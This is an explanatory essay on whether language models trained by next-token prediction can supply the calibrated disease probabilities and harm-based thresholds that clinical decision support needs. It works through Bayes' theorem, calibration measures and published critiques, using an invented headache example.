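# Next-token prediction and probabilistic decisions in clinical decision support

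## What does a clinical decision need, and what does a language model compute?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information for a decision about care, such as a drug-interaction warning, a risk score or a list of possible diagnoses. Conversational systems ask a patient or clinician questions to gather findings, then offer advice on diagnosis or management. Developers increasingly build these systems on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but critics doubt that the models suit the job. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, whereas a decision about a patient depends on how probable each disease is and how much harm each possible mistake would do. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting text cannot replace weighing probabilities, and it uses a separate Bayesian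 module to handle the probabilities.

Judging that argument requires some knowledge of both computations. The medical one is older, and most of it can be written in a few lines of arithmetic.

### From a finding to a probability

Diagnostic evidence is nearly always imperfect, because some patients with a disease lack its typical signs and some patients without the disease have them. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a 1989 primer by the physician Harold Sox and colleagues, therefore recommends stating uncertainty as a probability rather than with words such as "probably" or "possibly". A clinician can then use a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, to update the probability whenever new evidence comes in.

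The rule needs two inputs. The pre-test probability is the probability of the disease before the clinician takes a finding or test result into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The calculation is shortest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not (20% is odds of 1 to 4):

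post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Converting the result back from odds gives the post-test probability. The primer's example is the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken during exertion. About 70% of people with coronary artery disease have an abnormal result, compared with about 15% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio of an abnormal result is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7. An abnormal result therefore raises a 30% probability of disease to 67%. The test is much less useful for a man with typical angina, whose probability is already 90%. An abnormal result raises it to 98% and a normal one lowers it only to 76%, and most physicians would treat him either way.

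An invented case shows the whole calculation; none of its numbers is a clinical estimate. Suppose that of patients with a certain severe headache, 20% have a brain bleed and the rest have migraine. The pain came on suddenly in 90% of the bleeds and in 10% of the migraines. A clinician asks one of these patients about the onset, and she denies that it was sudden. Such a denial comes from 10% of patients with a bleed and 90% of patients with migraine, so its likelihood ratio is 1/9. Her odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 36, which is a probability of 2.7%. Counting out 1,000 such patients gives the same answer:

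| Sudden onset? | Bleeds | Migraines | Probability of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| No | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

The resulting probability depends as much on the starting probability as on the finding. In a general practice where only 5% of these headaches were caused by bleeds, the same denial would leave a 0.6% probability of a bleed.

Bayes' theorem is exact, but its inputs are often imprecise. The primer describes the choice of a pre-test probability as "largely guesswork" in practice. Published studies tend to report how many patients with a disease have a symptom, but the clinician needs to know how many patients with the symptom have the disease. Likelihood ratios also vary between studies. In thirteen studies of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer, the ratio for an abnormal scan ranged from 0.5, which would be evidence against spread, to 37. Multiplying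 the ratios for several findings is valid only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. If migraine patients with a sudden onset also tend to report a stiff neck, multiplying both ratios counts some of the evidence twice. The primer notes that researchers seldom test this assumption of independence.

### From a probability to an action

A probability of 2.7% does not yet settle whether to scan the patient. That depends on the costs of the two possible errors, and the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, and H the net harm of acting when the patient does not. Acting then brings an expected gain of p × B and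 an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

This value is the decision threshold. Above it, acting costs less on average than not acting.

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a missed bleed does 49 times as much harm as an unneeded scan. The threshold for scanning is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. The patient who denied a sudden onset has a 2.7% probability of a bleed, so she should have the scan. Sending home all 740 patients in the table who give her answer would avoid 720 unneeded scans but miss 20 bleeds, which do as much harm as 980 unneeded scans. If a model put her probability at 1%, an error of less than two percentage points, a clinician who relied on it would send her home.

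Thresholds in medical practice can be nearly this low. According to the 1989 primer, many physicians would start treatment for a clot in the lung at a probability of 5 to 10% if they could not safely order the definitive test. ADNEX is a statistical model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that its usual threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. When clinicians from different countries were asked what threshold they thought reasonable, they gave values from 5% to 40%. They differed because they viewed the harms differently, so better data on tumours would not remove the disagreement.

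Pauker and Kassirer later extended the idea to the choice of whether to test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test only in between. Similarly, a question in a conversation is worth asking if some answer to it could change what happens next. On its own, the question about sudden onset would not change the decision, because the patient needs the scan whether her probability ends up at 69% or 2.7%. The question becomes useful in combination with other findings. A further, independent finding that halved the odds would lower her probability from 2.7% to 1.4%, which is below the threshold.

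Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that the threshold model has rarely been used in practice, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones physicians act on. The model is better as a standard for judging decisions than as a description of how people make them.

### How good does the probability have to be?

Statisticians distinguish two properties of a risk score, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients with the disease above those without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If every patient with the disease is paired with every patient without it, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the disease has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Ranking patients at random gives an AUROC of about 50%. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities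 match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the disease.

A score can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Conversely, giving every headache patient a probability of 20% is perfectly calibrated over the whole group but does not distinguish between patients.

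Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 77.1% and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 77.6% but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206 despite its slightly higher AUROC. Researchers still tend to publish the AUROC without calibration, which *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, describes as the measure that machine-learning studies across medicine most often omit.

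Several measures summarise these properties. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. Its value depends partly on how the analyst groups the predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for all three. The Brier score and log loss reflect both calibration and discrimination, and both are strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score.

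Applied to the 1,000 invented headache patients, these averages turn out to say little about the decision:

| Probability given (sudden / not sudden) | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Bleeds missed at 2% threshold | Unneeded scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.2% / 2.7% (correct) | 90% | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 800 |
| 20% / 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 800 |
| 69.2% / 1% | 90% | 1.3 points | 0.075 | 20 | 80 |

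The bottom row looks almost perfect on every statistical measure, yet it does the most harm. Its 20 missed bleeds and 80 unneeded scans are together as bad as 1,060 unneeded scans, against 800 for the others. The score that gives everyone 20% does better because it sends everyone for a scan. This is why Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to report a measure of clinical utility as well. They favour net benefit, which is the proportion of patients who are true positives, minus the proportion who are false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold (here 1/49). The bottom row has a net benefit of 0.178, against 0.184 for scanning everyone, and a model that scores below a blanket policy like this does harm.

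A model that is well calibrated in one hospital may also be poorly calibrated in another, or in the same hospital later, because disease rates, referral patterns and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited after its development, its AUROC was 91%, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

### Programs that did the arithmetic

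Computers have been able to apply Bayes' theorem to patients for half a century. In the early 1970s, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) reports on 1,196 patients whom clinicians diagnosed with the help of a structured case sheet before the Bayesian program made its own diagnosis. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a later trial with eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% before the program was introduced to 65.3% with it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from that of other changes made at the same time, such as more systematic history-taking. MYCIN,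 which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, instead used several hundred if-then rules with "certainty factors" to suggest the causes of serious infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Pathfinder, begun in the 1980s, helped pathologists distinguish lymph node diseases, and later versions used a belief network, a graph that records which findings depend on which.

Few clinicians adopted such programs. Kesmen and colleagues blame the interface, which accepted only coded findings from a fixed list and so turned the clinician into a data-entry operator. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because physicians have not adopted the threshold model either, and it requires no computer or data entry.

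### What a language model computes

A language model accepts findings in ordinary words, so nobody has to code them. It outputs probabilities for the next word, not a probability of disease. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to each candidate. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, which uses a four-word vocabulary, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%.

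The model computes these percentages in two steps. First, a neural network converts the text so far into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Here the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Then the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

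The network also learns by predicting the next token. Developers run it over a vast body of text and, at each position, compute the log loss on the token that comes next. If that token is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.8; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.5. They then adjust the network's weights to lower the average loss. Statisticians use the same log loss to assess risk models, and with enough data it favours correct probabilities. But these are probabilities of tokens, and *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) points out that they cover only the next token.

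Picking the token is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. Most systems use something in between, usually by setting a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, 0.1 raises it to 95%, and 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

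These settings matter when estimating a risk from how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model is asked whether the headache patient has a bleed, and it assigns a probability of 2.7% to "Yes" and the rest to "No". Random sampling at temperature 1 would print "Yes" in about 2.7% of runs. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so "Yes" would appear in fewer than one run in a thousand. Greedy decoding would never print it.

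After this training, a network does little more than continue text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request of the same kind. Post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages, turns the text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model, still by next-token prediction, on examples of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the one that human or machine judges preferred. The preferred response can be false. In one pair from a widely used dataset, it states that all bottled processed foods in the US are called "smoothies". In the last stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for correctly solving problems whose answers can be checked, mostly in mathematics.

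That last stage also trains models to write out reasoning text before they answer. The model still predicts one token at a time, and each sentence of reasoning becomes part of the text so far and affects the probabilities of everything after it. For the headache patient, the model might work through the odds calculation in its reasoning text and get 2.7%, but it would produce that figure as a string of tokens, like the rest of the text.

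Two common ways to get a probability of disease from a language model are token probability and verbalized confidence. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer token such as "Yes". Verbalized confidence is a probability or confidence level the model writes out when asked. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, used both on hospital records. For token probabilities, they offered the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No" and applied the softmax to those two logits alone. For verbalized confidence, they asked how likely the diagnosis was and took the percentage in the reply. They stress that the models produce distributions over token sequences, not medical outcomes, so a researcher has to decide how to map one onto the other. The mapping is not obvious because, in free text, "brain bleed", "subarachnoid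 haemorrhage" and "SAH" can all refer to the same patient's condition, and the model divides its probability among the wordings.

### Who acts on the output

How much the mapping matters depends on what the system is for. When a language model assists a clinician, it suggests diagnoses or further questions, and the clinician examines the patient, forms an estimate and decides. For the headache patient, the model helps by putting a bleed on the list, and a reasonable ranking is enough for that. But the clinician may read more into the list than it contains. Gao and colleagues observe that a suggestion of pneumonia means something very different at 20% than at 90%, and they warn of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

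A model used as a risk estimator outputs a patient's risk, which a clinician or a written protocol compares with a threshold. ADNEX and QRISK2 work this way. Calibration is essential for this use, especially near the threshold, where estimates of 1% and 2.7% lead to different actions.

In autonomous triage, the software questions the patient, decides when to stop asking and tells her how urgently to seek care, without a clinician's involvement. It therefore has to collect the evidence as well as weigh it, and it applies a threshold whether or not its designers specified one. Its most dangerous error is under-triage, which means assigning a patient a lower urgency than her condition requires. Among the 1,000 headache patients, the 20 with a bleed but no sudden onset are most at risk of this error.

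## What exactly is the argument against next-token prediction?

No single paper contains the whole argument against next-token prediction. Three groups of critics each supply part of it, and put together it runs as follows:

1. A safe clinical decision rests on the probability of each candidate disease, given the evidence so far, and on a threshold that reflects how much harm each possible error would do.
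2. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens instead. In the words of Gao and colleagues, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".
3. Training does not teach the model what errors cost. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that neither pretraining (the initial training on text) nor preference training represents the fact that a missed catastrophe is far worse than an unneeded scan.
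4. A standalone model is one that itself chooses the questions, decides when to stop and names the diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues object that it has no explicit posterior (the current probabilities of all candidate diseases), no abstention threshold that a hospital can adjust, and no chain of reasoning that an auditor can check.
5. A standalone model is therefore unfit to make clinical decisions.

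The critics disagree about how much the argument rules out. Kesmen and colleagues want to strictly limit the language model to phrasing the questions and interpreting the patient's answers. They also reject hybrid systems that take their probabilities from a language model. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, object only to autonomous triage and exempt tools that assist a clinician.

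Sivanathan and colleagues describe a case close to the headache example. A 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, and the tool outputs no question about the onset. It suggests tension headache or migraine, adds subarachnoid haemorrhage (a type of brain bleed) only when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the model contained the necessary medical knowledge but that nothing in its training objective made it check for the missing fact. In the headache example, the probability of a bleed stays at about 20% if the patient says nothing about the onset, and falls to 2.7% only if the patient denies that it was sudden.

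The objection that next-token prediction ignores the harm of errors is weaker than it may seem. Risk models such as QRISK2 leave out that harm too, because a clinician or protocol applies the threshold afterwards. The omission matters when the model itself chooses the action, as in autonomous triage. Even there, it reflects current practice rather than a limit in principle, because a developer could reward a model for sending such patients to hospital.

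An explicit posterior does not account for the harm of each possible error either. Kesmen and colleagues' system, MoBayes, outputs a diagnosis once the probability of the most likely disease passes a single threshold. If a hospital set that threshold at 95%, MoBayes could output migraine, with a probability of 97.3%, for the patient who denied a sudden onset, even though her 2.7% probability of a bleed calls for a scan.

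### Objective, network or system?

Critics variously blame the training objective, the network or the system, sometimes in the same paragraph. The training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the probability of the next token or a reward. The network is the mathematical function that turns text into token probabilities. The system is the software around the network, which determines what the network receives, what the software stores and how an output becomes an action. Fixing a faulty objective requires different training, and fixing a faulty network requires a different kind of model, but engineers can fix a faulty system without changing the model.

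When Kesmen and colleagues call the fault architectural, they mean the design of the whole system, not the design of the network, which is the usual meaning of "architecture" in machine learning. Their remedy leaves the language model unchanged and moves the inference into a separate program. In one experiment, they filled that program's table of priors and likelihoods by querying the same language model that served as the standalone doctor, and they concluded that the gains were "architectural, not informational". The model must have had usable knowledge of how findings relate to diseases to supply such a table.

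They also state in their discussion that language models lack a persistent belief state and cannot compute how much a question would reduce uncertainty. Experiments that compare whole systems do not test these claims about the network. The missing belief state is also less damaging than it sounds, because a posterior depends only on the starting probabilities and the evidence. A program that reread the whole transcript at every turn could reach the same posterior as one that kept a running total. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models actually do this.

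The complaint about the missing abstention threshold has a similar weakness. A hospital could ask a standalone model for a percentage and accept only diagnoses above 90%. Kesmen and colleagues would presumably answer that the percentage is uncalibrated. That may be true, but then the problem is calibration, not the lack of a threshold.

Sivanathan and colleagues blame the next-token objective, together with tests that give the model a complete history that a clinician has already tidied up. Their remedies are mostly better tests, and they write that none of these "requires waiting for a new architecture". They also approve of a questioning policy that developers add on top of the model, which changes the system rather than the tests.

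*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) conflates the claims more completely. It contrasts the "architectural paradigms" of language models and diagnostic classifiers, but the differences it describes lie mainly in what developers train each one to output. A language model learns to give probabilities for words, and a classifier learns to assign diagnostic categories from examples that experts have labelled. The same kind of neural network can do either job. Toma and Yusupov also argue that both have a deeper limit, because they learn from populations and cannot give certainty about an individual. If so, the limit is not specific to next-token prediction, and it is not obviously a fault, since Pauker and Kassirer designed the threshold model for decisions without certainty.

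Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus more strictly on the system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. They object that "a language-model agent just outputs text", so a reviewer can read what it did but may not learn which findings led to a decision. They built Decision2Care, in which a model gives a probability for every option at each step of a hospital work-up and a separate program uses fixed rules to act on those probabilities. One patient had a clot in the lung that at first looked like gallbladder disease. The logged probability of a clot was 5% based on the history alone, 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. A reviewer can also delete a test result and rerun the case to see whether the diagnosis changes.

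Bao and colleagues ran the system on 546 emergency admissions. With Jev, a dedicated decision model, it named the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. When they replaced Jev with a general language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and read the probabilities of its answer tokens, accuracy was 87.2%, a difference well within chance. A general language model can therefore supply the probabilities in such a system without loss of accuracy, though this does not show that the probabilities are calibrated. Agents that worked in ordinary text reached 86.1% to 91.7% on the same admissions. On this evidence, the system has advantages in speed, cost and auditability but does not improve diagnosis.

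### Why a token probability is not a disease probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that the most probable wording may not express the right answer, because different wordings of the same concept split its probability. Suppose a model gives "migraine" 35% and "tension headache" 25%, then divides the remaining 40% among "brain bleed" (15%), "subarachnoid haemorrhage" (15%) and "SAH" (10%). A bleed is the most probable diagnosis at 40%, even though "migraine" is the most probable wording.

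*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this kind of competition cannot change the top answer when the total probability of all wordings outside the offered answers is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. This condition guarantees only which answer ranks first, which is not enough when an action depends on a threshold. If a model split its 2.7% for a bleed into 1.5% for "brain bleed" and 1.2% for "SAH", "migraine" would still be far ahead. But a program that read only "brain bleed" would find 1.5%, which is below the 2% threshold, and the patient would not get her scan.

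Adding up the probabilities of different wordings helps, but the total is still a probability of phrases. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a prompt yields 45% for "urgent review" and 15% for "immediate escalation", and a reworded prompt with the same information yields 20% and 40%. The leading phrase changes, but the total for urgent care stays at 60%. Dixon proposes that developers decide in advance which phrases mean which state, add up their probabilities, and then correct the totals using separate cases whose correct probabilities are known. In his example, the correction might turn 60% into 51%. He tested the method on financial text and simulated data, not on patients. It recovered the correct probabilities on new cases and was largely stable under paraphrase, although the order of the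 evidence still affected the result. The method does not change the network, which suggests that some of the gap between the probabilities of words and of diseases is a measurement problem.

Developers can avoid the problem of many possible wordings by offering fixed options, as Gao and colleagues did with "A. Yes" and "B. No", but the probabilities then depend partly on the prompt. A softmax over the two options' logits makes their probabilities add up to 100%, however small both were to begin with. If the model gave "A" 2% of its next-token probability and "B" 4%, with the rest on other tokens, the patient's calculated risk would be 33%. Adding a third option, such as "C. Not enough information", would change that figure even though the patient was the same. Gao and colleagues' own token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, a range so narrow that the patient's condition can hardly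 have affected them.

Text probability carries some medical information. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, took 392 published case reports, cut each one off before the diagnosis, and used a small language model to measure how predictable each of 11,698 suggested diagnoses was as a continuation. The 823 correct diagnoses tended to be more predictable than the wrong ones, with an AUROC of 66.6%. But when a list of suggestions included the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis was more predictable than every wrong one only about a quarter of the time.

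Some of that signal comes from the wording. A statistical model that used only features such as the length of the diagnosis and its overlap with the case description reached 63.9%. Predictability remained associated with correctness after the researchers adjusted for these features, so they don't account for all of the signal. The scoring model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

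### Text frequency and clinic prevalence

Even if a developer solved the problem of wording, the probabilities might describe the wrong population. People do not write about diseases in proportion to how often clinicians see them. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated how often medical abbreviations appear in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and counted them in discharge notes from the hospital database MIMIC-IV:

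| Abbreviation | Documents in Dolma | Uses in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| GBM (glioblastoma, a brain tumour) | about 204,000 | 1,824 |
| AFIB (atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat) | about 111,000 | 82,950 |

The ratio of tumour mentions to heart condition mentions is about 80 times as high in the training text as in the notes. The counts are of abbreviations, not patients, so they show a difference in language but are only weak evidence of a difference in prevalence.

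The headache example shows what such a mismatch could do to a decision. Imagine two models, each perfectly calibrated to the text it learned from. In the general text behind one of them, 5% of such headaches are bleeds. In the case reports behind the other, 50% are, because doctors tend to write up unusual and instructive cases. Both models apply the correct likelihood ratio of 1/9 when the patient denies a sudden onset:

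| Source of the starting probability | Bleeds before the question | Bleeds after the denial | Scan at a 2% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 5% | 0.6% | No |
| The clinic's patients | 20% | 2.7% | Yes |
| Case reports | 50% | 10% | Yes |

The model calibrated to general text would miss all 20 bleeds among the patients who deny a sudden onset. The model calibrated to case reports leads to the right action here, but using it would result in too many scans. For example, if a further independent finding halved the odds, the clinic's probability would fall below the threshold, but this model's would be 5.3%, still above it.

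A clinic that knew the starting rates in its own patients and in the text could correct the error by multiplying the model's odds by the clinic's starting odds and dividing by the text's. For the model calibrated to general text, odds of 1 to 171 become 1 to 36, which is 2.7% again. The correction works only if findings are as informative in the text as in the clinic. Suppose textbooks describe a sudden onset in 99% of bleeds, but the true figure is 90%. A patient's denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/90, and a model that started from the correct 20% would end at 0.3%.

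It is less clear how closely real models follow the frequencies in their training text. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) ranked demographic groups for each of 89 diseases by how often group and disease appeared together in the Pile, a large text collection. It compared these rankings with those implied by models' logits and, for 15 diseases, with official US prevalence. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence, and neither preference training nor further training on medical text corrected them. But the models' rankings often differed from the text counts too, especially on which racial or ethnic group came first, so the models were not simply reproducing the frequencies in the text.

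The comparison with prevalence may be too harsh on the models. At least one of the test sentences said that patients with a disease are "usually" members of a certain group. Whether that is true depends on the group's size as well as its rate of disease. Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate, but they are a small part of the population, so even a model with perfect knowledge would rate the sentence as unlikely for them. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones.

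The model's predictions depend on all the preceding text, so how often a bleed follows a history like this patient's matters more than its overall frequency. A prompt that states the clinic's own rate could in principle shift the model's probability to match.

### What each claim requires

Any one of the three claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

- The fault lies in the training objective if next-token training and the usual post-training leave a model's disease probabilities miscalibrated, or leave its actions insensitive to the harm of a missed disease. For the fault to be a lasting one, changes to the rewards, the prompt or the calibration must also fail to cure it.
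- The fault lies in the network if no training or prompting can make a language model represent the probabilities of the candidate diseases and update them correctly as findings arrive. A single language model that did so reliably, across many patients and conversations, would refute this claim.
- The fault lies in the system if a language model makes worse decisions when it runs the consultation alone than when a separate program tracks the probabilities and applies the threshold, with the same medical knowledge available to both. The case for a Bayesian module in particular also requires that simpler additions do worse, such as applying a threshold to the model's own answer-token probabilities.

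## Does training on next tokens rule out calibrated probabilities?

Next-token training does not rule out calibrated probabilities, and in theory it favours them, because log loss is a strictly proper score.

### What log loss rewards

The proof that log loss is strictly proper is short. Let p(y) be how often token y really follows a given text, and let q(y) be the model's probability for it. The expected loss is

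−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right depends only on how unpredictable the text is, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the same result holds for whole documents.

Suppose a model learns from the records of the 1,000 invented headache patients, each of which ends with the word "bleed" or "migraine". Of the 740 records in which the patient denied a sudden onset, 20 end with "bleed". The average loss on that last word depends on the probability the model gives to a bleed:

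| Probability given to "bleed" | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.261 |
| 2.7% (correct) | 0.124 |
| 1% | 0.134 |

Ignoring the denial and staying at 20% greatly increases the loss, so training pushes the model hard to use the finding. Training pushes much less to correct an estimate of 1% to 2.7%. If each record were 500 tokens long, that correction would lower the average loss per token by only 0.00002, yet 20 patients with a bleed were sent home because of this error. The theorem describes a perfect minimum, which real training never quite reaches, and log loss gives no extra weight to errors near a decision threshold.

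A critic might object that the model still predicts words, not diseases. But the patient's disease affects which words come next:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(disease | text) × P(next words | disease, text)

The first factor in the sum is the posterior. Suppose that bright light hurts the eyes of 80% of the migraine patients and 30% of the bleed patients, whether or not the onset was sudden. When a patient is asked about light, a model should give "yes" a probability of 79% if she has denied a sudden onset and 45% if she has confirmed it. A network could memorise those two numbers without representing any disease. But 20 yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations, and tracking the probable disease is a far more compact way to predict the next answer.

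### Do networks learn to do the inference?

Nearly all current language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict symbols from processes with a few hidden states. The researchers could calculate the exact posterior over those states after each symbol. They found that a linear function of the network's internal activations reproduced this posterior, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol. At least in a toy problem, a transformer can therefore hold the kind of belief state that Kesmen and colleagues say language models lack.

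Large language models follow Bayes' theorem less exactly. One test uses the martingale property, which requires the weighted average of the possible future probabilities to equal the current one. Before the clinician asks about the onset, there is a 26% chance that the headache patient will say yes, which would raise the probability of a bleed to 69.2%, and a 74% chance that she will say no, which would lower it to 2.7%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the current probability. If it were 30%, merely planning to ask would be a reason for more concern.

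In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether language models update coherently on sequences of data points in the prompt. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. The models they tested are now old, but the result shows that good next-token prediction does not guarantee coherent updating in practice.

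### From tokens to meanings

Even when token probabilities are well calibrated, the probability of one condition is split between wordings such as "brain bleed" and "SAH". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) show in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why calibration can extend to meanings. They ask a model the same question 50 times at temperature 1 and group the answers by meaning, usually with another language model. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If the model is calibrated over meanings, the largest group is correct in 70% of the cases where it holds 70% of the answers.

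Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem states that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if its log loss can't be reduced by adjusting the probabilities of whole groups of answers according to its confidence. Suppose that on some set of questions, 70% of a model's answers fall in its largest group, but that group is correct for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every wording in that group whenever the confidence is 70% would reduce the log loss. They then assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy for the network to learn. The adjustments needed for calibration should be easy to learn when the network can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

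They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had no post-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. But when base models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident, because their repeated answers often disagreed even though the most common one was nearly always right.

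That exception matters for clinical use because current models often reason before they answer. The experiments also measured calibration only for the most common answer, which for the headache patient is migraine. Good calibration for migraine is only weak evidence that a 2.7% probability of a bleed is accurate.

### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

Pretrained models state falsehoods confidently, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how a model can do this and still be well calibrated. They consider the texts to which a model gives more than a certain small probability. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training data.

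Pretraining should keep δ small. Suppose these texts make up 70% of what the model generates but 60% of the training data. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 at s = 1, so a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss. In general the size of this slope is δ, and it must be zero when the model has reached a minimum of the loss. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a low ECE because it involves only one threshold. A model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would still meet it.

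Kalai and colleagues then prove that a model with a small δ must still make errors. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether a statement's probability is above the threshold. The model generates errors at a rate of at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus δ and another term that is usually small. Some facts follow no pattern, so no classifier can get them right without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made a similar argument for a simpler setting.

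These errors are not always a problem for a risk estimate. A model that spreads its probability over 365 possible birthdays represents the uncertainty correctly, and the error appears only when the software has to print one date. If a model gives the headache patient a 2.7% probability of a bleed and prints "migraine", the printed answer will be wrong for 20 of the 740 patients like her, but a program that reads the probability can still order the scan.

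The second half of the argument is about the tests developers use to choose models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

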